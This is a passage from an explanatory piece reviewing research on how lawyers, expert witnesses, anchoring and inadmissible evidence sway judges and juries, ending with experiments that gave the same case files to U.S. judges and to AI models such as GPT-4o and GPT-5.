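A few lawyers did much better than the averages. Lisa Blatt won 88.9% of her cases for private clients and Paul Clement 75.8%, but only two others among the fifteen lawyers with the most appearances won more than 60%. The highest rates in any such list are likely to be partly luck. They may also reflect the cases those lawyers chose, or which side they represented, since petitioners won 61% of the time overall.

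Reputation is even harder to separate from skill. An advocate who expects to return to the Court has a reason not to mislead it, and McAtee and McGuire think this helps to explain why justices listen to experienced lawyers. A judge who relies on a lawyer's record of honesty may be using good information, but the same argument would then carry less weight from a lawyer the judge did not know. The trusted lawyer's client would benefit from that reputation, which is separate from the quality of the advocacy in the case.

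Reputation may have influenced Blackmun's grades. His notes sometimes recorded where a lawyer had studied or which justice the lawyer had clerked for. When John Roberts, the future Chief Justice, argued a case in 1989, Blackmun noted that he had clerked for William Rehnquist. Lawyers from leading law schools and former clerks got higher grades on average. They may have argued better, or Blackmun may have expected them to and listened more generously.

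## Jurors, trial lawyers and expert witnesses

Trial lawyers have more ways to influence a decision than appeal lawyers do, because they are still building the record. They choose and question the witnesses, and address the jury at the start and end of the case. Jurors usually have no legal training, and may hear opinions from expert witnesses on subjects the jurors know little about. A juror who can't check an expert's reasoning has to decide whom to trust, and may do so for reasons that have little to do with the merits.

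### How much room the evidence leaves

If the evidence in most trials points clearly one way, lawyers can't change many verdicts by argument alone. Researchers can gauge how clear the evidence is by checking how often two adjudicators who hear the same trial agree on the verdict. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked 555 American judges how they would have decided criminal cases they had tried before a jury in the 1950s. Judge and jury agreed in 78% of the 3,576 trials. In personal injury cases they agreed 79% of the time, according to *Decisionmaking About General Damages*.

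Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2005), in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, repeated the exercise with 318 felony trials held in 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. Judges and juries agreed in 75% of cases overall, ranging from 64% in Washington to 89% in Phoenix. In most of the disagreements in both studies, the judge would have convicted and the jury did not.

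These rates are less impressive than they sound, because much of the agreement would occur by chance. Kalven and Zeisel's judges would have convicted 83% of defendants, and the juries convicted 67%. Two adjudicators who convicted at random at those rates would agree in about 61% of trials. The judges and juries, who heard the same cases, agreed in 78%, which is less than half of the way from 61% to complete agreement.

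Eisenberg and colleagues also asked judges and jurors to rate the prosecution's evidence from one to seven. Their counts give the following rates of agreement.

| Prosecution's evidence | Agreement, using the judge's rating | Agreement, using the jurors' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (1 or 2) | 81% of 26 trials | 62% of 29 trials |
| Medium (3 to 5) | 70% of 149 trials | 68% of 149 trials |
| Strong (6 or 7) | 86% of 113 trials | 95% of 97 trials |

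By either rating, about half of the trials fell in the middle group, where judge and jury disagreed about 30% of the time. The evidence in those trials could apparently support either verdict. The 95% figure for strong cases is probably too high, because jurors rated the evidence after reaching their verdict, and convicting someone may have made the evidence seem stronger.

Kalven and Zeisel asked the judges why the jury had disagreed with them. Farrell and Givelber report in *Liberation Reconsidered* (2010) that different views of the evidence accounted for 54% of the disagreements, and the jury's feelings about the defendant or the law for 40%. The remaining 6% were due to either a difference in quality between the lawyers or facts that only the judge knew. Disagreements of all kinds, including hung juries and convictions on different charges, arose in about 30% of the trials, so by this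 count unequal lawyers explain a disagreement in fewer than 2% of trials.

The 6% may understate how often lawyers matter, because the judge and jury heard the same lawyers. It includes only cases in which a lawyer swayed one and not the other, so it misses those in which a defence lawyer persuaded both to acquit. It also relies on the judges' guesses about what moved the jury. Farrell and Givelber found that in the later study, judges predicted the jury's verdict correctly in 81% of trials, but in only 69% of those where they expected an acquittal. Judges who can't reliably predict acquittals may not explain them well either. An early reviewer, John Kaplan, noted another weakness. The first version of Kalven and Zeisel's questionnaire asked only whether the lawyers were experienced.

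Kalven and Zeisel's liberation hypothesis holds that jurors follow the evidence when it is clear, and that close evidence frees them to act on their feelings. Temple Law School's *The Liberating Properties of Weaker Evidence* summarises a 2009 test of the hypothesis by Devine and colleagues, who used surveys from nearly 200 criminal trials. Juries were more likely to convict when the charge was serious, when the judge reported a lot of pretrial publicity, and when the legal professionals considered the trial complex. Several factors of this kind correlated strongly with the verdict when the evidence was ambiguous.

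Devine and colleagues studied 114 trials in *Evidentiary, extraevidentiary, and deliberation process predictors of real jury verdicts* (2016). The strength of the prosecution's evidence strongly predicted convictions, while most other factors had weak to modest relationships with the verdict. Advocacy therefore probably does not routinely override strong evidence. But a lawyer who finds a good witness makes the evidence stronger, so the measure of evidence strength in such a study will include some of the lawyer's work.

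### Ratings of trial lawyers

In the survey of felony trials in four cities, judges, jurors and opposing lawyers also rated each lawyer's skill from one to seven. In *Slipping Away from Justice*, Shinall (2010) used the ratings from 320 trials to test whether skill changed the verdict. She controlled for the type of crime, the race and sex of the defendant and victim, and the number of witnesses, experts and exhibits on each side.

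A prosecutor whom jurors rated one point higher was about 30 percentage points more likely to win a conviction, or 23 points in a simpler version of the model. Jurors' ratings of the defence lawyer didn't predict convictions, and neither did ratings by judges or opposing lawyers. Shinall concludes that the prosecutor's skill is crucial and that the defence lawyer's has no effect.

Both halves of that conclusion are doubtful. Shinall writes that jurors rated the lawyers before deliberating, but Eisenberg and colleagues, some of whom ran the original project, say that court staff gave jurors the questionnaires only after the verdict. If so, jurors who had just convicted someone may have inferred that the prosecutor had done a good job. The judges rated the lawyers before the verdict, and their ratings showed no such relationship. Even if jurors had also rated the lawyers before the verdict,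 Jeffrey Lax's objection to Justice Blackmun's grades would apply, because a strong case makes a prosecutor look skilful.

The finding that defence lawyers have no effect is also much less certain than it looks. In the simpler model, a defence lawyer whom the judge rated one standard deviation better reduced the chance of conviction by about 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 9-point reduction to a 3-point increase. In Travis County, a lawyer one standard deviation better than average raised dismissals by 2.4 points, and a study of 320 trials could easily miss an effect of that size.

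A study of real jurors in Iowa found stranger results. *The Influence of Jurors' Perceptions of Attorneys and Their Performance on Verdict* (2011) analysed questionnaires from 572 people who served on federal juries there between 1997 and 2009. They rated each lawyer from one to five on seven measures, including preparation, sincerity and the closing argument. When the prosecutor or plaintiff's lawyer was rated one point higher for the closing argument, the odds of a verdict for that side were about five times as high, but when that lawyer was rated one point higher for sincerity, the odds were only a quarter as high. When a defence lawyer was rated one point higher for the opening statement, the defence's odds of winning were one-seventh as high.

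A good opening statement is unlikely to do a defendant so much harm. The study suggests that some defence lawyers may promise evidence in the opening and then fail to produce it, but a statistical explanation seems more likely. A juror who likes a lawyer tends to give high marks for everything, so the seven ratings rise and fall together. This makes their separate effects hard to estimate, and a regression can give one rating a large positive effect and another a large negative one. Jurors also gave their ratings after the verdict. Those from the same trial shared one verdict, so the study had far fewer than 572 independent results.

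In an earlier study, from 1986, Linz, Penrod and McDonald collected ratings of trial lawyers from students as well as from jurors and the lawyers themselves. The students watched fifty trials and rated the lawyers on qualities such as enthusiasm and clarity of speech. According to Shinall, none of the ratings had a statistically significant effect on the outcome, although fifty trials are too few to rule out an effect. Defence lawyers rated their own performance much more highly than the jurors did.

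Experiments can hold the evidence fixed and change only the lawyer. In 1996, Hahn and Clayton gave participants a summary of an assault and robbery trial and a video of the defence lawyer questioning a witness. Participants were more likely to acquit when the lawyer was aggressive than when passive. In 1981, Pyszczynski and Wrightsman found that a long opening statement by the prosecutor led mock jurors to favour conviction early and keep that view to the end.

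Real jurors seem to make up their minds more slowly. In a survey of more than 3,500 jurors cited in the Iowa study, only 6% said they had begun to favour one side after the prosecutor's opening statement. They said the testimony and deliberations had influenced them most. Jurors may not notice what first influenced them, but an opening statement probably also matters less in a real trial, where several days of evidence follow it.

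### How an expert persuades

Suppose the landlord blames the tenant for breaking the boiler, and each side calls a heating engineer. The tenant's engineer says a valve corroded over many years, and the landlord's says someone forced it. An adjudicator could assess their reasons, for example by asking whether forcing a valve would leave the marks in the photographs. If the explanations are too technical, she may instead rely on signals such as the engineers' qualifications or how confident they sound.

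Psychologists distinguish between central and peripheral routes to persuasion. In the model that Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, people who are both able and motivated to judge the content of a message do so, which is the central route. Otherwise they rely more on peripheral signals, meaning things other than the content. The distinction resembles the one between making a new point and wording an old one better, since in both cases the worry is that something other than the reasons changes the decision.

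Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, tested the theory with a videotaped civil trial about whether PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, could have caused a plaintiff's illness. Two scientists testified. Cooper and colleagues made four versions of the trial, varying one expert's credentials (stronger or weaker) and the complexity of the testimony (simple or highly complex). Each mock juror watched one version and gave a verdict.

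The mock jurors in *Complex scientific testimony* found the expert with stronger credentials more persuasive, but only when the testimony was highly complex. When it was simpler, they relied mainly on its content. The experiment had only 54 participants, or about 14 for each version. With groups that small, a difference would have to be about 0.8 standard deviations to be statistically significant. The result for complex testimony fits the theory, but the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of credentials on jurors who heard the simpler version.

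Someone who can't assess two engineers' reasoning may do well to trust the one with more training. But credentials are weaker evidence in court than elsewhere, because each side can look for a well-qualified person who will support it. If ten equally qualified engineers examined the boiler and two blamed the tenant, the landlord could call one of the two, and the adjudicator would never hear that most of the ten disagreed.

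An expert's fee can work against the side that pays it. In experiments published in 2000, Joel Cooper and Isaac Neuhaus found that mock jurors tended to see a highly paid expert who testified often as a "hired gun", and distrusted the testimony. Fees are a crude sign of bias, since the best experts may charge the most, but they are relevant because they can give an expert a reason to please the client.

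Sanja Kutnjak Ivković and Valerie Hans interviewed 55 jurors from seven civil trials for *Jurors' Evaluations of Expert Testimony* (2003). The jurors said they considered the experts' qualifications and motives, but also whether the testimony was clear, complete and consistent with the other evidence. This is some reason to doubt that jurors simply follow the most impressive expert. But interviews can't settle the matter, because a juror may sincerely cite the content of the testimony when the expert's credentials persuaded her.

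Expert testimony seems to have a limited effect on the average verdict. A 1999 meta-analysis by Nietzel, McCarthy and Kern found a modest effect in experiments on testimony by psychologists and psychiatrists. This kind of average compares having an expert with not having one. It doesn't measure how much a better expert would add, which is more comparable to the effect of a better advocate.

Field data on the value of experts can be badly misleading. In Shinall's analysis, each additional defence expert was associated with an increase of 15 to 21 percentage points in the chance of conviction. She suggests that defendants need several experts only when the prosecution has a lot of evidence against them. If so, the additional experts were a sign of a weak defence case and did not cause the convictions.

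### Whether adjudicators notice bad science

A well-spoken expert would be less of a danger if adjudicators could recognise poor research. American judges are supposed to exclude unreliable expert evidence before the jury hears it. The Supreme Court gave federal judges this job in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* in 1993.

In a study published in 2000, Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff had Florida judges read about a sexual harassment case in which the plaintiff wanted a psychologist to testify about her own research. They gave some judges a sound version of the research and others a flawed one. They also varied whether a peer-reviewed journal had published it. Neither change clearly affected whether the judges would admit the testimony.

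One of the flaws was a missing control group. Suppose a psychologist finds that 60% of women in an office with sexual posters feel uncomfortable at work. If she never questions women in offices without such posters, she can't say that the posters are the cause, because 60% of those women might feel uncomfortable too. The flaw is simple to explain but easy to miss, since the reader has to notice that the comparison group is absent.

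Lawyers could make up for a judge's mistake by challenging the research themselves, but they seemed no better than judges at spotting the flaws when Kovera and McAuliff gave them a similar test in a 2009 study. In 2019, Chorn and Kovera varied the reliability of the psychological test behind an expert's opinion (whether it gives consistent results) and its validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to measure). They found that neither influenced the decisions of judges, lawyers or mock jurors about the expert's evidence (*Variations in Reliability and Validity Do Not Influence Judge, Attorney, and Mock Juror Decisions About Psychological Expert Evidence*).

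A judge who admits sound and unsound research equally often is not swayed by the quality of the research, just as a judge who decides by tossing a coin is not swayed by the arguments. But she may be more open to peripheral signals, because if she can't tell two studies apart, she can only compare the experts themselves.

People sometimes pass such tests. *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse* examined a case in which a child reported abuse and then withdrew the accusation. Some mock jurors heard an expert describe research findings on such cases. Others heard about "child sexual abuse accommodation syndrome", an older theory with a weaker scientific basis. The research-based testimony received higher ratings for credibility and rigor.

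The research-based testimony led to more guilty verdicts than the control testimony did, but not to more than the testimony about the syndrome. The participants recognised the better evidence on a questionnaire, but this apparently did not change how they decided the case. Recognising it may also have been easier than noticing a missing control group, since an expert who describes a body of research openly tells jurors why they should trust it.

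In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, a psychologist who has studied the subject for about thirty years concludes that judges, lawyers and jurors are all poor at evaluating the quality of expert evidence. Most of the experiments concern psychology, though, and adjudicators may do better or worse with other sciences. Psychology deals with everyday behaviour, so people may feel able to judge a conclusion without examining the method behind it.

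### Cross-examination and opposing experts

Courts rely mainly on two remedies for bad expert evidence. In cross-examination, the opposing lawyer questions the expert and can expose the flaws. The opposing side can also call an expert of its own. (Some researchers hope that debates between AI systems could expose false claims in a similar way.)

Either remedy could help jurors tell sound studies from flawed ones, or it could just make them more sceptical of both. Suppose that 60% of jurors accept a sound study and 60% accept a flawed one. After a good cross-examination, 60% might still accept the sound study but only 30% the flawed one. Researchers call this ability to distinguish between them sensitivity. If acceptance of both fell to 30%, jurors would make fewer mistakes about flawed studies but more about sound ones.

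Experiments on cross-examination have produced conflicting results about which of these happens. In a 2017 mock-jury experiment, *Individual versus group decision making*, one expert relied on a high-quality study and the other on a low-quality one. A verdict counted as scientifically accurate if it followed the better study. Cross-examination that exposed the weaker study's flaws made mock jurors more sensitive to the difference in quality, partly by making their deliberations more productive.

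Some earlier experiments found that cross-examination didn't help. Those experiments left out deliberation, which may explain the different result. If three of twelve jurors understand why a missing control group matters, they can explain it to the other nine when they deliberate, but an experiment that questions each juror alone will count those nine as having failed to understand.

In all such experiments, the researchers write the cross-examination, so the fictional lawyer already knows what is wrong with the expert's study. Real lawyers have to find the flaw themselves, and Kovera and McAuliff's results suggest that many would miss it. The benefit of cross-examination therefore depends heavily on the quality of the lawyer. A lawyer who spots the flaw gives jurors a new point about the evidence, and the reasons for hearing both sides support this kind of persuasion.

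Opposing experts have done worse in experiments. In 2008, Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera gave mock jurors a written trial in which an expert testified for the defence. They varied the quality of his research and whether the prosecution called its own expert in reply. Hearing the second expert made jurors more sceptical of expert testimony but not more sensitive to its quality. Guilty verdicts rose by about as much when the defence expert's research was sound as when it was flawed, and it made no difference whether the prosecution's expert explained the flaws.

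According to the Association for Psychological Science's article, too, cross-examination and opposing experts help jurors only some of the time. Opposing experts are also rare in ordinary criminal trials. In the four-city survey, the prosecution called an average of one expert per trial, while the defence called about one for every seven trials. Most defendants in the survey had court-appointed lawyers, who may have had trouble getting money for experts, as appointed lawyers in Philadelphia did.

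### Experts who lean toward the side that hired them

When opposing experts disagree, each side may have picked someone who already agreed with it, or the experts may have changed their opinions to suit whoever hired them. Researchers can't separate these explanations using ordinary cases, because lawyers choose their experts.

Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues solved this problem with random assignment in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, and randomly told each expert that they were working for either the prosecution or the defence. The experts then scored the offenders on two standard tools for assessing the risk of reoffending.

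Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give the same offenders higher risk scores than those who believed they were working for the defence. The gap was as large as 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap that large means the average prosecution expert scored an offender higher than about 80% of defence experts did. The gap was larger on a checklist of psychopathic traits, which leaves more to the expert's judgment, than on a tool based mainly on facts such as the offender's age and previous convictions.

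The experiment shows that being hired by one side can change an expert's opinion, even when nobody chose the expert for their views. It had no neutral group for comparison, so it can't show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both. Not every expert leaned toward the client. In real cases the gap between the two sides' experts may be wider, because lawyers can look for sympathetic experts and work with them for months.

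An expert who leans in this way partly acts as an advocate while appearing independent. The bias also affects the evidence as well as the argument, because a risk score is part of the record. A judge who ignored both lawyers' speeches and relied only on the record would still rely on a number that depends partly on who paid for it.

### From mock jurors to real juries

Most of the evidence on expert witnesses comes from people who knew they were not deciding a real case. They may pay less attention than real jurors and so miss flaws that real jurors would notice. Many are students, and many read a short transcript instead of watching a trial. The four-city trials lasted nearly five days on average, with eight or nine witnesses. A change in one expert's credentials is usually a much larger part of a one-hour experiment than of such a trial, so experiments may exaggerate its effect.

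Researchers can make experiments more realistic, but this takes more effort. *The effect of verdict system on juror decisions*, a meta-analysis on a different aspect of jury trials, found only ten suitable studies, some of which used transcripts or audio recordings. The best ones used videos of about an hour, filmed in a real courtroom with actors or legal professionals. *Science, Technology, or the Expert Witness* (2016) studied forensic testimony by combining an online experiment with a realistic simulation that used actual jurors or people eligible to serve.

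Many experiments also measure only individual opinions, while real juries decide as a group. Deliberation can make a small effect on jurors much larger. Suppose each of twelve jurors independently has a 50% chance of favouring conviction, the initial majority always prevails, and even splits go each way half of the time. The jury will convict 50% of the time. If a better prosecutor raises each juror's chance of favouring conviction to 60%, the jury will convict about 75% of the time. In a stronger case, where each juror's chance rises from 80% to 90%, the jury's conviction rate rises only from about 99% to nearly 100%.

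In the 2016 study of 114 trials, juries were more likely to acquit when an identifiable group of jurors or the foreperson argued for acquittal, while arguing for conviction had essentially no relationship with the verdict. Jurors may therefore persuade one another in ways that lawyers don't control. Edwards (2026) uses a model of deliberation to estimate how much a change in jurors' preferences affects the chance of a different verdict, and applies it to real criminal trials, including some with ineffective defence lawyers and some in which prosecutors made improper arguments.

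## Experiments that give judges and AI models a fixed case file

Mock-jury experiments can change one expert or one cross-examination and keep the rest of the trial the same. Researchers have run similar experiments with sitting judges, and more recently with AI models, by giving them written case files that differ in only one feature.

Suppose a hundred judges read the file on the tenant with the broken boiler. Fifty, chosen at random, get a version in which she is a paramedic, and the rest get one in which she is a drug dealer. If 60% of the first group and 30% of the second find for her, her occupation probably changed some decisions. Bargaining, new evidence and missed deadlines can't affect the result, so the gap reflects how judges respond to the file.

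The tenant's lawyer might well mention her occupation, but it has no bearing on what "in writing" means. Many experiments on judges test the effect of information like this, which an advocate can supply but which should carry no legal weight. Judges who respond to it are persuadable in the least defensible way, because neither a new point nor a clearer argument has changed their minds.

### Suggested numbers

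A lawyer who asks for damages usually names a figure. Psychologists have found that people choosing a number tend to stay close to one they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. In many experiments, participants awarded more when the plaintiff demanded more, even though the evidence was the same.

The amount a plaintiff demands may partly indicate how severe the injury is, since badly injured people tend to ask for more. But *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) cites a 1996 study by Chapman and Bornstein in which a higher demand raised the award without making the injury seem more severe. Some researchers think an absurd demand backfires by making the plaintiff less credible, while others have found that even extreme demands raise awards.

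Judges are susceptible to anchoring too. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich reported in 2001 that a figure in a defendant's meritless objection could act as an anchor. In experiments by Englich, Mussweiler, Strack and others, some with professional judges, prison sentences moved toward the term a prosecutor demanded, and even toward one suggested by a journalist or a computer science student. The prosecutor's demand still had an effect when participants knew it was random.

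Bystranowski and colleagues combined 29 studies of legal decisions, with 8,549 participants. Seeing an anchor moved decisions by 0.58 standard deviations compared with seeing none. Decisions made after a high anchor differed from those made after a low one by 0.91 standard deviations, which means the average person who saw the high anchor chose a higher number than about 82% of those who saw the low one.

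These averages may be too high, because Bystranowski and colleagues found signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished. Most of the studies used mock jurors, and there was preliminary evidence that legal expertise makes a difference. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a much larger analysis not limited to law, found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations between high and low anchors, which remained large after a correction for unpublished results. The effect was weaker or absent when the number was present but participants were not asked to compare it with their own estimate. A formal demand, which a judge has to consider, may therefore influence her more than a figure a lawyer mentions in passing.

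Anchoring favours a party only if the other side does not cancel it out. A defence lawyer can name a low figure in reply, but researchers disagree about how well this works. If it does work, anchoring will distort a decision most when one lawyer uses it well and the other does not.

### Evidence that judges should ignore

Courts exclude some evidence because it might mislead, and some for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A client's private conversation with her lawyer, for example, may reveal the truth, but clients would stop being frank if courts could use such conversations. Jurors may never hear excluded evidence, but a judge sitting without a jury often has to hear it to rule on whether to exclude it, and must then ignore it when deciding the case.

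Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, tested 265 sitting judges at five judicial conferences. Several kinds of excluded information influenced their decisions:

- a demand that a party had made in settlement talks
- a private conversation between a lawyer and client
- the sexual history of a woman who said she had been raped
- a plaintiff's criminal convictions
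- information that the government had promised not to use at sentencing

The information influenced judges even when they were reminded that it was inadmissible or had just excluded it themselves. An earlier experiment by Landsman and Rakos found that excluded evidence affected judges about as much as it affected adults eligible for jury service.

The judges could, however, ignore evidence obtained by violating a defendant's right to a lawyer. They could also ignore what a search had found when deciding whether the police had good enough grounds for it. Jurors may not be able to ignore evidence of the first kind. A review of research on jurors, quoted in Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain*, found that excluded evidence had a small but robust effect on verdicts even when jurors were told to disregard it. When the evidence favoured the prosecution, the instruction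 was less successful if the judge gave no reason for it or said that the evidence was illegally obtained.

Unlike a random number, excluded evidence can make a decision more accurate. A judge who learns that a tenant privately admitted breaking the boiler, and rules against the tenant for that reason, may be right about who broke it. But the judge has still violated the rule that limits her to the record, and has given an advantage to any lawyer willing to mention excluded evidence.

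### The war-crimes appeal

Researchers have given some case files to both judges and AI models. Spamann and Klöhn wrote one such file for their study of U.S. federal judges, *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016). They adapted it from a real appeal by a general whose army had supported another force in the wars in the former Yugoslavia. The trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting that force's crimes against civilians. The deciding question in the appeal was whether the prosecution had to prove that he "specifically directed" his help toward the crimes.

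The file had four versions, each combining one of two defendants with one of two real precedents. The defendant was either a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. One precedent required proof of specific direction, which favoured reversing the conviction, and the other did not, which favoured upholding it.

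Spamann and Klöhn report that the defendant's character influenced the judges more than the precedent did, the opposite of what law professors had predicted. Judges upheld the two men's convictions at rates that differed by 45%, while the precedent had no detectable effect.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) later gave the appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o, running each version 25 times. They compared its decisions with those of 31 judges and of 91 law students from a follow-up experiment. The gaps they report between the groups imply the following rates.

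| Defendant | Precedent favours | Judges upholding conviction | Students upholding conviction | GPT-4o upholding conviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Upholding | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Sympathetic | Reversing | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic | Upholding | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Unsympathetic | Reversing | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Across both precedents, the judges upheld 56% of the sympathetic defendant's convictions and 93% of the other defendant's, a gap of 37 points. These figures come from data that Spamann and Klöhn had corrected for three judges whose written reasons contradicted their votes. Only about eight judges saw each version of the case, so the percentages for individual versions are very uncertain. The strangest result, that judges upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction more often when the precedent favoured reversing it, may be due to chance.

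The judges' apparent indifference to precedent is harder to dismiss. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, 2021) describes a later experiment that gave 299 judges from seven countries the same kind of appeal and also found no effect of precedent.

None of the judges in the first experiment mentioned the defendant's character in their written reasons, so judges' explanations, like jurors', can leave out what swayed them. (Posner and Saran note that remorse might arguably bear on the defendant's intent, which would make it legally relevant, but no judge gave that reason.)

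Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o decided more like the students than like the judges, following precedent and ignoring sympathy. But it followed precedent only loosely. It upheld 98% of convictions when the precedent favoured upholding them, and still upheld 76% when the precedent favoured reversal. The students' rate fell further, from 92% to 60%. Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o leaned toward upholding convictions because most real appeals fail. Its decisions were not necessarily wrong, since neither precedent was binding.

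The trial judgment and the precedent were too long for GPT-4o, so it worked from summaries. Posner and Saran suggest that summarising may have removed subtle signs of the defendant's character, which could explain why sympathy did not sway the model. But by their own account, those signs appeared only in the agreed facts and the parties' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

Other models that read the whole file gave mixed results, so not all language models are indifferent to sympathy. Posner and Saran ran each model at two randomness settings. Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant at both settings, and GPT-4.1 did so at one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher toward him at one setting, and Gemini 3 Pro showed no effect at either.

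Whether sympathy affects a model's decisions can also depend on the instructions. GPT-4o showed no sympathy effect even when Posner and Saran told it to consider sympathy because real judges often do. When they asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, sympathy did make a difference. They write that this brought the model closer to the judges, but they also report that it agreed more often with the sympathetic man's conviction, the reverse of what the judges did.

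When Posner and Saran later repeated the 100 GPT-4o runs with the same files and settings, 24 of the decisions changed. Any test of whether a new argument changes a model's decision has to allow for this variation, usually by running each version of the file many times.

### The road accident

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 U.S. federal judges 50 minutes to decide a dispute closer to most judges' work than an international war-crimes appeal. A woman was severely injured in a car that her friend was driving, and a court had valued her pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. The judges only had to decide whether to apply Kansas law, which capped such damages at $250,000, or Nebraska law, which had no cap.

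The experiment had a 2×2×2 design, meaning that three features each took one of two values, for eight versions in all:

- **Court.** A Wyoming court had to follow a rule, which was to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A South Dakota court had to follow a standard, a looser test that asks which state has the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann intended this to mean the state where both friends lived at the time of the accident.
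- **Place.** Either the accident happened in Kansas and the friends lived in Nebraska, or the reverse.
- **Sympathy.** Either Parker or Rodgers was the more sympathetic, through details such as working as a paramedic or dealing drugs.

The court and the place together determined the expected answer, and sympathy was not supposed to matter. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave each version of the same materials 25 times to GPT-5, then OpenAI's most advanced model. The table combines the two sympathy conditions.

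| Court | Accident in | Friends lived in | Expected law | Judges who applied it | GPT-5 runs that applied it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas (cap) | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska (no cap) | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska (no cap) | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas (cap) | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

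The judges gave the expected answer in 32 of 61 cases (52%), about what chance would produce, while GPT-5 gave it every time. The 52% mostly reflects South Dakota, where 48 of the judges sat. Judges followed the South Dakota standard in 22 of 48 cases (46%) and the Wyoming rule in 10 of 13 (77%). At those rates, two groups of equal size would have had an overall rate of about 61%.

Sympathy had little apparent effect this time. Judges chose the cap in 33% of cases when Rodgers, who would have to pay, was the more sympathetic party, and in 29% when Parker was. With only about thirty judges in each group, the experiment could have missed a true gap of 20 percentage points. Still, it does not support the idea that judges always favour the more likeable party.

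Many judges seem instead to have wanted Parker to receive full compensation. The cap was applied by 9 of the 28 judges for whom it was the expected answer, while 23 of the 33 who were expected to award full damages did so. The 2021 draft of Klerman and Spamann's article calls this result unexpected, and it is uncertain because the groups were small. In a summary that Lutzi (2023) posted on a law blog, Klerman and Spamann describe it as some bias toward plaintiffs. Parker's injuries were equally severe in every version, so the experiment cannot show whether a lawyer who described them more vividly would have increased that bias.

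Posner and Saran also tried seven other models. Gemini 3 Pro, like GPT-5, gave the expected answer in every run. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 92% of runs, GPT-4o in 90%, o4-mini in 79%, Llama 4 Maverick in 75%, and GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout in 50% each. None of the models favoured the sympathetic party, not even the two that had done so in the war-crimes appeal.

GPT-5's 200 decisions are not comparable to those of 200 judges because, as Posner and Saran accept, running one model again is more like asking the same person again. The judges also had a time limit and no clerks or colleagues to help them. All the runs concerned one dispute, so the result is strong evidence that GPT-5 was consistent on this question, but much weaker evidence of how it would decide other cases.

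### Whether the judges were wrong

In the 52% figure, every departure from the expected answer counts as an error. Posner and Saran doubt that this is fair for South Dakota, whose standard requires judges to weigh several connections, including where the injury happened, where the parties lived and where their relationship was centred. According to an official comment, a shared home state is only "likely" to matter most. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, car rental and medical treatment all happened there, which may have been a legitimate use of discretion.

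If either answer was acceptable in South Dakota, clear errors were possible only in the 13 Wyoming cases, where three judges departed from the rule. Two of them relied on an exception for laws that offend the court's public policy. If that exception was available to them, only one departure is unexplained, and GPT-5's lead over the judges nearly disappears. Legal realists and their critics disagree about whether judges should have such discretion.

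Some judges did make mistakes, however. Of the 17 South Dakota judges who chose Nebraska when the expected answer was Kansas, nine said the friends lived in different states. That was true only because Rodgers had moved after the accident, but the test depends on where they lived when it happened. GPT-4o made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 wrong decisions in that version.

The comparison between rules and standards is also hard to interpret because Wyoming's and South Dakota's tests differ both in how strict they are and in which state's law they favour. Suppose 65% of judges always apply the law of the place of the accident, and the rest always apply the law of the shared home state. They would give the expected answer 65% of the time in Wyoming and 35% in South Dakota. Wyoming's rule would seem to constrain judges better than South Dakota's standard, even though all of them had ignored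 it.

GPT-4.1 behaved almost exactly like this. It followed the South Dakota standard every time and the Wyoming rule never, so it must have applied the law of the shared home state in every run. Its 50% score came from that fixed choice rather than from guessing. Separating the two explanations would require a court with a strict rule favouring the home state and another with a loose standard favouring the place of the accident. Klerman and Spamann acknowledge the problem, and their published article finds at best weak evidence that rules constrain judges more than standards do. The problem does not affect GPT-5's perfect score, since that model gave the expected answer under both the rule and the standard.

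### The parties' memoranda

Every file in the road-accident experiment included a legal memorandum for each side. Klerman and Spamann wrote both memoranda and adapted them to the facts of each version, but never tested what would happen if one side's was better argued. The war-crimes experiment varied the defendant and the precedent, but it didn't vary the quality of the briefs either.

GPT-5 read an argument for the wrong answer in each of the 200 runs and never accepted it. This is some evidence that an ordinary argument for the wrong side will not mislead it when the question has a fairly clear answer. But GPT-5 always had the right side's memorandum as well. Nobody tested whether it would have done as well if the right side's lawyer had missed the main point or the wrong side's lawyer had been exceptionally good.

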